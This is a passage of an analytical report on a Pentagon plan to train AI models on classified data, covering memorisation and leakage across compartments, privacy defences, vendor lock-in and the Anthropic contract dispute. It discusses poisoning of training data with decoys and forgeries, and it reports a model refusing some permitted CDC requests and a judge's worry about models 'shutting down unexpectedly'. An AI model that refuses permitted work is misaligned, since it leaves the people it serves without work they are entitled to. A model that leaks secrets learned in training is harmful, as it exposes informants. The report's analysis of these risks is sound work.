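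Training on classified data could hinder this project, because many users may not be allowed to see all of it. A compromise would be to offer a general model to all users on the secret network and versions trained on classified data only to small groups, but this would mean more models to test and maintain.

Enterprise Agents is meant to produce a "playbook" for building agents that do office work. An unnamed Pentagon source cited by Potomac Officers Club said personnel had already built more than 100,000 agents in five weeks with a Google tool on GenAI.mil, for jobs from analysing images to drafting reports. Stanley's examples of agents on the platform included ones that search federal law and answer questions about the law of armed conflict.

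An agent that quotes a regulation should look up the current version rather than recall an old one from its training. Most of these documents are also unclassified, which leaves little reason to train on classified data for this work. Some offices handle classified budgets and contracts, but their staff would presumably benefit more from agents that can open the right files than from models trained on them.

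### Is data from past wars useful against a new opponent?

In these projects, classified training looks most useful for recognising enemy equipment and signals. How well it works will depend partly on how closely the old data resembles data from the next war.

Hegseth counted "combat-proven operational data from two decades of military and intelligence operations" among America's advantages and wrote that no other military could replicate it. Stanley instead compared the Department with private companies, telling Congress that it has operational data none of them can match. His claim is easier to accept. It is also the better argument for the training plan, because it means that AI companies couldn't get the same material elsewhere.

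Hegseth's claim is true in a narrow sense, because China did not fight in Iraq or Afghanistan and can't have the American records unless it steals them. But those records may not be much use against a different enemy. Stanley recalled that analysts in the earlier wars spent 16-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Much of that video presumably shows insurgents, pickup trucks and dusty roads, filmed by slow aircraft that the insurgents could not easily shoot down. In a war with China, analysts would need to identify warships, jets and missile launchers, often from satellites and despite jamming.

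Models usually work best on material that resembles their training data. A model trained on the old video might learn to treat a truck beside a low wall as suspicious, which would be no help in a container port. Courtney describes a similar problem inside the American forces, where a Navy model trained on sonar recordings is no use to the Army without Army data. The Department seems to expect this too, since Stanley's regional data centres would fine-tune models for each theatre.

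Some of the archive should still be useful. Records about America's own equipment don't depend much on the enemy. A worn bearing in a helicopter engine, for example, gives similar warning signs over Iraq and the Philippines, although salt air may wear it out faster. Old video could also teach models general skills, such as following a moving vehicle from an unsteady camera. Data on enemy equipment, languages and tactics is less likely to remain useful.

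Tactics may go out of date fastest. Owen West, who directs the Defense Innovation Unit, told the House subcommittee that changes to drones in Ukraine decide who is winning "month to month and sometimes week to week". He also said that the Department had no programme for armed drones a year earlier. He presumably meant cheap attack drones, since the United States has flown armed Predators for decades. Ukraine and Russia probably have more useful records of this kind of fighting than the Pentagon does.

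The war with Iran has produced newer data about an enemy with missiles, drones and a regular army. Stanley told the subcommittee that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days with the help of Maven and the War Data Platform. Records of those strikes are more relevant to a war with another state, but they need careful labelling. A strike on a building doesn't prove it was a missile store. A model trained to copy the targeting decisions would learn the mistakes along with the successes, so someone would have to check afterwards what each target really was.

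Hegseth's claim may be strongest for the intelligence half of the archive. American satellites, ships and aircraft have watched China's forces for decades, so those records at least concern the right opponent. But they show peacetime behaviour. Armed forces often reserve some radar settings for war, so the archive may not contain the signals that matter on the first day of fighting.

The Pentagon could test much of this cheaply. The official O'Donnell cited described a trial with commercial satellite images. In that trial, engineers could train a model on vehicles in the Middle East, test it on vehicles in East Asia, and then add East Asian examples a few hundred at a time. If 500 local pictures helped more than 50,000 old ones from elsewhere, the two-decade archive would be much less valuable than Hegseth suggested, at least for this task.

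### How long would a tuned model stay up to date?

Training on classified data also makes it harder to meet Hegseth's rule that the latest models must reach the forces within 30 days of release. Engineers can't tune a model until they have it, so the tuned version always arrives later than the ordinary one.

Suppose a company releases a new model every R days. The Department deploys each one on day 30, and tuning, testing and approval take another T days. The tuned version is then ready on day 30 + T. It rests on the company's latest model only until the next release on day R, which gives

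share of time up to date = max(0, R − 30 − T) / R

The "max" makes the share zero if the next model comes out before the tuned version is ready. If a new model comes out every 90 days and T is 30 days, the tuned version is ready on day 60 and stays current for 30 of the 90 days, or one third of the time. If T is 60 days, the tuned version is ready on the day the next model comes out, so the share is zero.

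| Days between releases (R) | T = 15 | T = 30 | T = 60 | T = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 180 | 75% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 365 | 88% | 84% | 75% | 67% |

The calculation assumes that releases come at regular intervals, that the Department always deploys and starts tuning on day 30, and that it tunes every release from one company. If the Department instead wanted to tune whichever company's model was best, R would be shorter. Emil Michael thought the lead changed every month, which would make R = 30 and the share zero, however fast the engineers work.

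Training looks better under other assumptions. Hegseth gives the Department 30 days to deploy each model, so it seems fair to compare the tuned version with the newest model the Department has deployed, not the newest one on sale. The share then becomes max(0, R − T) / R. With releases every 90 days, that is two thirds when T is 30 and one third when T is 60. It would also help if engineers got the model on release day and began tuning at once, because a 60-day process would then finish on day 60 instead of day 90.

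The biggest uncertainty is T. With a release every 90 days, Courtney's three to six months for approval alone would bring the share to zero under either measure. Even finished models have arrived late. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived about eight weeks late, on 31 August, even though it was for unclassified work. Microsoft once took 18 months, or about six 90-day cycles, to put GPT-4 on the government's secure cloud, according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*.

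Security officials might approve later tuned versions much faster than the first if they approved the tuning process once and then checked only what had changed. Without something like that, a tuned model on a secret network would usually be at least one release behind.

### Could the Department still replace the model?

Hegseth also wants the Department to be able to swap parts of its AI systems quickly. A tuned model can formally meet this demand and still be hard to replace, because the skill it gained in training is stored in one company's weights. If an analyst's mapping software has a standard, well-documented connection for AI models, a rival company could plug in its own model in an afternoon, but the new model might confuse launchers with fuel trucks until engineers had trained it too.

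The company that tunes first would also gain an advantage, because its engineers would already have clearances and know the data and which methods work. When the contract came up for renewal, a cheaper rival would have to ask the Department to pay for months of training before it could show comparable results.

The break with Anthropic gives some idea of how long changing suppliers can take. In September, about seven months after the administration designated the company a supply chain risk, a tenth of the move was still unfinished. It isn't clear from public accounts how much of that time went on approvals, software changes or the special features of Claude Gov. Retraining would presumably have slowed the move further. This may soon matter in practice, because Vincent reported in September that the Department was already making early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, though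 that phrase could describe models tuned without classified data.

The Department's best protection is to keep everything except the weights in a form that any company can use. The same labelled images can train one company's model this year and another's next year. The Department can compare both models on the same test questions, as long as neither was trained on them. The tasks and scoring program used in reinforcement learning are also reusable, because the scoring doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer.

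Courtney proposed that the services label data in the same way and share it through a common store, which he thought could begin working within 180 days. At present, one service may not be able to retrain another's model because the two use different labels and file formats. He also wanted every model to come with an "AI bill of materials". It would record the training data, the steps and settings that engineers used, any existing models they built on, the results of security tests and the government's rights to each part. A new supplier could start from that record instead of from scratch.

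Even with these steps, switching models would take work, because settings that suit one model may not suit another. Contracts would also need to cover data that a company's model had helped to write or label, since AI companies often forbid customers to use a model's output to build a competing one. For the most important tasks, the Department could tune two companies' models on the same data from the start. This would roughly double the work, but the Department would have a replacement ready.

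Good tests would also help to settle whether an out-of-date tuned model is a problem. Hegseth ordered the Department to deploy new models quickly, but he did not order it to remove old ones. When a congressman asked the witnesses whether one language model could meet every user's needs, Stanley answered "No". So the Department could give most staff the newest general model and let radar analysts keep an older tuned model that does their job better.

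That could easily happen with radar, where tuning helped so much that general models might need several releases to catch up. The advantage is less certain with military text, because GPT-5 beat the specially trained South Korean model. A sensible rule would be to test every new release, with retrieval, on the same hidden questions as the tuned model, and to switch when the new release does better. Until then, the Department would have to keep the older model secure and persuade its maker to continue supporting it after other customers had switched to newer ones.

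## What secrets could a trained model leak, and how does the strategy weigh that risk?

A model tuned on classified data could leak secrets from that data. Aalok Mehta of CSIS worried less about leaks to the open internet than about a shared model revealing one group's secrets to another inside the Department.

The Department can guard against outside leaks with methods it has used for decades. The weights stay on a closed network in a guarded building, so an outsider would have to steal them or recruit someone with access. Those barriers don't stop the model from leaking secrets to its own users. A logistics officer with a top secret clearance could ask a shared model an innocent question about port visits and get an answer based on an informant's report she isn't authorised to read. She might not realise it, because the answer wouldn't carry the report's markings.

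A document store can prevent this by keeping a list of who may open each report and checking it before passing any text to the model. If the officer isn't on the list, the model never receives the report, so the report can't affect the answer.

Training removes that checkpoint. One report may raise a weight slightly and another may lower it, leaving a single number with no record of what each report contributed. Software can deny someone access to the whole model, but it can't withhold one report's contribution to a weight. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes it as nearly impossible to separate privileged knowledge cleanly from a model's general abilities without degrading the model.

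Engadget suggested that a model trained on classified data could give more detailed answers about situations that resemble past events the public doesn't know about. The detail that makes such an answer useful also makes it a leak if the user isn't allowed to know about those events.

### One model for three compartments

Suppose the Department trains a model on data from three compartments, which 1,000, 800 and 600 people can access, and only 50 people can access all three. Unless someone can show that the model won't reveal what it learned, only those 50 can safely use it. Combining the data may make the model more capable, but it also reduces the number of users from as many as 1,000 to 50.

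Three separate models would serve everyone. The three access lists total 2,400 names, but the 50 people on all three account for 100 repeats, which leaves 2,300 users if nobody else is in more than one compartment. Those 50 would have to question all three models and combine the answers themselves.

The Department could also train a model for every combination of compartments. Three compartments would need up to seven models, and ten would need up to 1,023 (2ⁿ − 1 for n compartments). With retrieval, one model not trained on classified data could serve everyone, as long as the document store checked each person's permissions.

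### How much do models memorise?

The compartment problem would be less serious if training left a model with general skills and no trace of particular documents. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model can store by training small language models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random sequences of symbols, the same kind of test that Tan and colleagues later ran on adapters. The amount stored rose with the number of sequences, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per weight in a similar test with random labels, so the figure depends on the set-up.

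Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. Models trained on small collections could reproduce passages from them. When a collection held more information than a model could store, the model began to learn general patterns instead. With enough text, it completed passages from its training data hardly any better than passages it had not been trained on.

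That is reassuring about public models, which train on enormous amounts of text, but less so about a military archive. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights could store 3.6 trillion bits. A million ten-page reports might contain about 30 billion bits, assuming 3,000 characters a page and one bit per character after compression. That is less than 1% of the model's capacity, so lack of room wouldn't force the model to generalise. The comparison is rough, because a finished model has already used much of its capacity on public data, and Morris and colleagues measured capacity only in far smaller models.

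Experiments on fine-tuning are closer to the training plan. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) attached an invented patient number to each of a set of real medical cases and trained models to give the diagnosis. They then asked for the diagnosis from the number alone, which a model could give reliably only from memory. Across this and other tests, models memorised more when the training set was small, training ran too long, each training step was large, or the model couldn't work out the answer from the rest of the record. Larger models did not consistently memorise more if training stopped when performance on unseen examples peaked.

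Rare secrets were the hardest to protect. In one test, the researchers put 20 random numbers, each the answer to a question about one person, into a training set of 2,000 examples based on job applicants' files. The model memorised the 20 numbers almost perfectly. Its average error on unseen examples, which engineers normally watch to decide when to stop training, still looked normal because the other 99% of examples dominated it. A model trained on an archive of routine ship sightings could likewise memorise a few reports from a well-placed informant without the average error showing it.

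A model can store a secret without revealing it, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge about their own measurements of adapters. But a model can also leak information without reciting its training data. In some of Morris and colleagues' tests, a simple check scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing, at telling whether a passage had been in the training data, even though the model reproduced none of the passages. In intelligence work, confirming that the government holds a particular document can itself be a leak.

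### Can separate models or adapters keep compartments apart?

Giving each compartment its own model is the safest design, because no model's weights contain secrets from more than one compartment. A version that needs fewer resources uses adapters, the small sets of extra weights trained in low-rank fine-tuning. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes AdapterSwap, a system that loads only the adapters each user is authorized to use. The main model stays frozen during training, so deleting an adapter removes everything its training added.

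*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to make a model's knowledge of a subject available only to some users. The researchers trained models with 800 million weights on general text and four specialist subjects, including virology and nuclear physics. Training separate models took five times as much computing as training one. Adapters separated the subjects about as well and took about as much computing as a single model. But when the researchers switched on all the adapters together, as the 50 people admitted to all three compartments would want to do, performance fell in every category.

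The researchers' own method, GRAM, builds a separate module into the network for each subject, and they could combine these modules without the loss. But it has a serious drawback for protecting secrets, because about half of the training steps on specialist text in this experiment also changed the weights that all users share. Although switching off the nuclear module made the model much worse at nuclear physics, specific facts from the nuclear documents might remain in the shared weights. Adapters on a frozen model avoid this risk.

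All of these designs need accurate labels. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, the unlabelled specialist text ended up in the general training set. With the specialist subjects supposedly removed, the separate models and the adapter system were still as good at those subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. GRAM was as good as an ordinary model 60% of the way through. Mismarked reports could cause the same problem in a military archive.

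Some designs, such as *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), require a user to supply a password, or key, to activate an adapter. The key controls which adapter is used but not what that adapter has learned, so it offers no protection against an authorised user or someone with a stolen key. *PermDoRA* (2026), which also stores each subject in its own adapter, reports that a test could still distinguish between subjects better than chance (0.65 versus 0.5) and concludes that the arrangement gives no strong guarantee of privacy.

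Dividing the archive also makes each training set smaller, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found increases memorisation. But *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) suggests that small specialist sets may reduce it without eliminating the risk. If Ustaomeroglu and colleagues are right, separate adapters would prevent leaks between compartments but make leaks within each one more likely. Leaks within a compartment matter less, but they are still a concern because need-to-know applies even to people in the same compartment.

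### Removing duplicates and adding noise

Removing repeated documents takes little effort and clearly helps. In Tan and colleagues' test with planted eight-digit numbers, the adapter stored on average 4.5 of a number's 26.4 bits after the number appeared once, which narrows 90 million possibilities to about four million. After four appearances, about 180 possibilities remained, and after 16, about six. Software can easily find identical copies of a report, but finding every report that mentions the same submarine base in different words is much harder.

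Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. During each training step, the program limits how much any one record can change the weights and adds random noise. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability, and smaller values of ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) give more protection. If ε is 2, including a record in the training data can make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ, so someone who examines the finished model can learn only a limited amount about whether that record was included.

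Google used ε = 2 for a model with one billion weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that its researchers tested about a million samples of the training data and detected no memorisation. Training it this way made the model much less capable. It scored 11.2% on a general knowledge quiz, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary Google model of the same size, and the researchers judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

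Fine-tuning with differential privacy can also make a model state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older open model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They asked it to write articles on AI and science topics from that set and checked what share of its claims were true.

| Training | Limit on one record's influence (e^ε) | True claims, AI topics | True claims, science topics |
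|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | About 8.9 million times | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | About 2,980 times | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The AI articles are the better guide to secret data, because most of their subjects did not exist when the original model was trained. Fine-tuning on them with ε = 8 brought no measurable benefit. The researchers also found that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. Differential privacy would therefore work much better for teaching a model a general skill, like recognising a type of ship from thousands of images, than for teaching it about rare events.

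The guarantee also covers one record at a time, but one informant's identity could influence hundreds of reports. If a secret appears in k records, the main limit weakens from e^ε to e^(kε), and δ also grows. With ε = 2, the limit for a secret in seven reports is about 1.2 million, which is too high to give much protection.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues developed a more targeted defence, TRAP. It divides the data in half and trains a reference model on one half. While the real model trains on the other half, the program penalises it for predicting any text much better than the reference model does, since that advantage probably comes from memorisation. This reduced memorisation almost to the level of an untrained model with little loss of accuracy, whereas differential privacy lost most of the gains from fine-tuning. But TRAP has no mathematical guarantee, and the researchers did not test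 it against attackers who adapt to it. It would also presumably fail to protect a code name that appears throughout the archive, because both models would learn it.

### Checking answers and guarding the weights

The Department could also filter each answer before the user receives it. The filter might block a list of code names or a known set of coordinates, but it would probably miss a paraphrase, or several answers that are harmless individually but reveal a secret together. It would also need its own list of secrets, which the Department would have to protect. As Roland and colleagues point out, filters leave the underlying knowledge in the model, so they work best as an extra layer of protection.

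The Department would also have to treat the weights as classified, whatever other defences it chose. An adapter file for a model with seven billion weights might be only 80 megabytes, but Tan and colleagues estimate that it could hold at least ten megabytes of data that can't be compressed further. Guarding the file protects against theft but doesn't prevent leaks to people who are allowed to use the model.

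### What if some of the intelligence is false?

Opponents try to deceive intelligence agencies with decoys, forged documents and lying informants. A model trained on pictures of decoys labelled as real launchers would learn to mistake decoys for launchers in new pictures. Annett and Giordano include corrupted data and manipulated models among the new ways to disrupt a military force without physically attacking it, but they discuss the danger only in general terms.

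If a model retrieves reports from a document store, staff can remove a forged one from the store. If the model was trained on the forgery, engineers would have to go back to an earlier copy of the model, train it again without the report and repeat the tests. They can do this only if they recorded where each training example came from. Compartmenting classified information also makes a forgery harder to spot, because fewer people can compare the report with other evidence.

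### Does speed outweigh "imperfect alignment"?

Hegseth weighed speed against safety in one sentence of the January memo. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to the Department of War's text.

Hegseth did not define "alignment". In AI research, it means making a model behave as people intend. In office language, it means agreement between plans or departments. Hegseth used the word that way twice elsewhere in the memo, when he said his strategy was "aligned with" Trump's AI Action Plan and when he told the CDAO to make sure existing policies aligned with his orders. The sentence also comes just before an order to measure how fast projects deploy their tools. He may therefore have meant that offices shouldn't wait for everyone to agree, but the technical meaning is at least as natural in a memo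 about AI models.

On the technical reading, Hegseth has a good argument. No model is perfectly aligned, so an office that waited for perfection would never deploy one. Delay also does harm, because analysts keep missing launchers with the old tool while officials test a new one, and nobody records those misses as a failure of AI policy. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Hegseth as saying that barriers to data sharing and testing were "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, which concerned national policy more broadly, one team similarly argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk and that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow.

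Hegseth compared two risks without measuring either. He ordered the CDAO to track speed but set no measure of alignment. He also ordered measures of how AI affects missions, so Inkstick overstated the point when it objected that he measured success by the rate of adoption and not by "reliability or performance". But the mission measures may reveal a fault only after troops have relied on the tool.

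Reliability is a practical concern. According to the Brennan Center, Maven's algorithms reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60% of the time in good weather in 2024, and only 30% of the time in snow. The Pentagon has also halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its testing. Hegseth's sentence doesn't distinguish between tasks, but the right balance depends on the task, since a badly drafted email does far less harm than mistaking a bus for a missile launcher.

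The harm from a mistake depends largely on whether the Department can undo it. In 2025 the Army warned that it could not tell whether unauthorised users could reach data in a battlefield communications system from Palantir and Anduril, which it called a "black box". The Brennan Center reports that the Army has apparently dealt with the problem, which supporters of speed could count as a success. But a software update can only prevent further leaks, and can't make an informant's name secret again once it has reached the wrong person.

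Hegseth's general remark about speed probably doesn't cover security leaks. A model that accurately answers an honest question using a secret from another compartment is doing what the user intended, and the offices that set it up may be in complete agreement. It is still a failure, because the user had no right to the answer. Hegseth dealt with access to data in a separate passage, where he required any release to be "consistent with security guidelines". It would be a stretch to read the remark about speed as cancelling that condition.

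Hegseth's instruction to approach risk trade-offs and agencies' "equities" as if the country were at war is more relevant to leaks. An official could cite it to overrule an agency that wanted to keep its reports out of a training set. But war makes some secrets more valuable. Engineers may have years to respond if a missile's true range leaks in peacetime, but in wartime the leak could get a crew killed the next day.

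NSPM-11, the White House memorandum, is more explicit about security. It requires testing and other measures to assure the "confidentiality" of AI systems, and it includes "data loss or spillage" in its definition of incidents that need a response. In separate assessments in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, thought the memorandum treated speed and safeguards as joint requirements instead of a trade-off, while Michael Horowitz, who used to work at the Pentagon, was more doubtful that people would trust the Trump administration to carry out the safeguards.

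## On what terms do AI companies work with the Department?

A company would need a contract with the Department before it could train a model on classified data. In the January memo, Hegseth required the Department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic would not accept that term without two exceptions, and the Department has since moved nearly all its classified work to Anthropic's competitors.

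### What does "any lawful use" mean?

AI companies usually sell their models with a usage policy, a list of things customers agree not to do. In his memo, Hegseth rejected such limits under a heading that called for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". A law-firm post on LexBlog interpreted the memo to mean that usage policies should not restrict the Department more than the law does.

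Suppose a company's policy bans tracking people with location data bought from brokers. If the Department's lawyers concluded that a purchase was legal, the new clause would let analysts run the data through the company's model anyway. The government's lawyers would decide whether to allow this use instead of the company, unless Congress or a court stepped in.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's lawsuits, describes this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth's January memo extended the demand to every AI supplier.

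A model may refuse requests that the contract permits. Lin described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, separate software monitors for harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and customers agree to a usage policy. An "any lawful use" term removes only the usage policy. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

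A company could accept the clause, letting the Department use its finished model for any lawful purpose, and still decline to train a version on classified data. But under Hegseth's order, a company that rejects the clause can't sell the Department AI services at all, even if it is willing to do the training.

### What did Anthropic and the Department disagree about?

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the company had obtained a top secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. Its policy for the Department already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. During the talks, Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human control.

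Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run them and that a mistake could be grave. Anthropic limited surveillance because it was concerned that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. An agency might lawfully hold many scattered facts about a person that would reveal little until software combined them, so a promise to obey the law gave less protection than it seemed to.

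The Department argued that a supplier may not set military policy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and Trump wrote that such decisions belonged to the commander-in-chief. Emil Michael made the more practical objection that a commander under missile attack could hardly wait for a software company's approval. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

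Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the two limits. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei had told the Department before the ban that the company had no objection to it.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Department had no interest in either of the disputed uses, according to the radio station WFMD. Each side still had something to lose by giving way. Other suppliers could ask for limits of their own if the Department accepted Anthropic's, and without those limits Anthropic would depend on how future officials interpreted the law. The Department can also rewrite the Pentagon directive that contains the main rules on autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered an update to it in June, as Crowell & Moring noted.

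Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, he called the company's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without its limits on use. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

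At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies like the Department six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

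### Is the ban still in force?

Part of the ban on Anthropic is still in force. A "supply chain risk" designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products could expose its systems to sabotage or spying. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts. The Intercept correctly reported in early September that a judge had overturned the ban, and Michael correctly said that month that a second designation still stood.

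| Measure | Court | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Federal trial court in California | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Federal trial court in California | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under a 2010 defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal trial court in California | Lin struck it down |
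| Designation under the 2018 Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | Appeals court in Washington | A panel upheld it, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. She also found that the 2010 law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, did not cover the company's conduct. She wrote that the Department could still choose another supplier, but that law did not allow Hegseth to forbid all contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

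On 25 September, the appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about the other designation, by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought the Department had acted reasonably. Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Huamani (2026) reported for AP, in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work.

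The judges disagreed about more than the wording of two laws. Lin stressed that Anthropic can't view, change or switch off a model once the Department has installed it. To alter Claude, the company has to train a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. By the time she ruled, the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a "backdoor" and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

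Katsas was worried about an earlier stage, writing that the Department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that the model would not do work the Department considered authorised. Companies do shape each new model during training, and tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. This is true of every supplier, so the argument against Anthropic in particular depends on whether the Department had good reason to distrust it. Lin found little in the record besides the company's public criticism and its stance in negotiations.

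Classified training would make this kind of trust more important. Installing a finished model requires little further work from its maker, but the training plan could bring a company's engineers into the facility to change the model's weights. The Department would have to rely on their good faith or have its own staff check every step.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. He relied on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they suggest the September ruling may not be final.

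#### Could the Department punish a company for refusing to train?

Anthropic told the court that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade group, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, as had some OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity.

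The fear is reasonable, but the ruling doesn't fit a company that declines to train on classified data very well. Katsas was concerned about models failing during operations that depended on them, and turning down a new project doesn't create that danger. A company that trained a model and tried to restrict its use after the military had come to rely on it would be much closer to Anthropic's position. NSPM-11's clause on ending contracts adds to the pressure on suppliers.

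### Who replaced Anthropic?

xAI and OpenAI both reached agreements in February 2026 to put their models on classified networks, and Google followed. On 1 May the Department announced agreements with eight companies for its secret and more sensitive networks, and Anthropic was not among them. None of the announcements shows that a company has agreed to train on classified data.

OpenAI reportedly completed its deal on 27 February, the day of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed", The Intercept reports. OpenAI says the agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. That is puzzling, because the first two closely resemble the limits for which the Department banned Anthropic.

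OpenAI's limits might only restate what the law and Pentagon policy already forbid, in which case they would be compatible with "any lawful use". In a leaked note to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge because he had just lost the business to OpenAI. The contract's "System Oversight" section might help settle the question, but the government blacked out all of it.

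Replacing Claude took longer than planned. On 5 March the Department's chief information officer gave offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about a tenth of the classified work still had to be moved off Claude. The court fight may explain some of the delay, because Lin had kept one of the designations suspended since March. Michael said the work on Maven had moved months earlier and that he expected to finish the rest by the end of September.

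The military also kept using Claude after the ban. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command was using it in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Trump's phase-out period allowed this, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude was an unacceptable risk. Anthropic pointed out in court that the Department was contradicting itself, because it wanted to keep Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it.

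### What do the contracts contain?

The contract papers that The Intercept obtained run to more than 400 pages and cover Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each of the July 2025 agreements had a ceiling of $200 million, which doesn't show how much the Department actually paid. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence and "warfighting".

The Department could share test data and mission briefings with the companies, which promised in return to brief it on how their models performed and what they expected future ones to do. The companies also agreed to comment on the Department's plans for adopting AI, join simulated exercises and forecast the risks of their own products. Google was to brief officials, sometimes in classified settings, on how adversaries use AI.

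Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that the risk forecasts create a conflict of interest. She wanted independent assessments instead. The companies know their unreleased models better than any outsider, so the Department has good reason to ask them. But a supplier that helps write its customer's strategy can steer that strategy towards its own products, and a supplier that judges the dangers of its own model has an incentive to play them down.

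The OpenAI amendment of 27 February went further by allowing company engineers into combatant commands and the headquarters below them. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, said the papers showed engineers "working in lockstep" with the Department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The text that The Intercept quotes describes only engineers helping government staff set up and use OpenAI's system. An engineer who does that every day would still learn a lot about what the military wants from a model.

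In the readable text of the 2025 contracts, the closest reference to training is a vague hope of "iterative refinement". Later versions added products for the companies to deliver, but the government removed the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. These products could include a classified training project or something much more ordinary.

The papers on xAI and Google have no oversight section like OpenAI's. This is only weak evidence that those companies accepted fewer controls, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks when The Intercept published its findings in September.

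#### Was the clause on "minimal refusal rates" only a draft?

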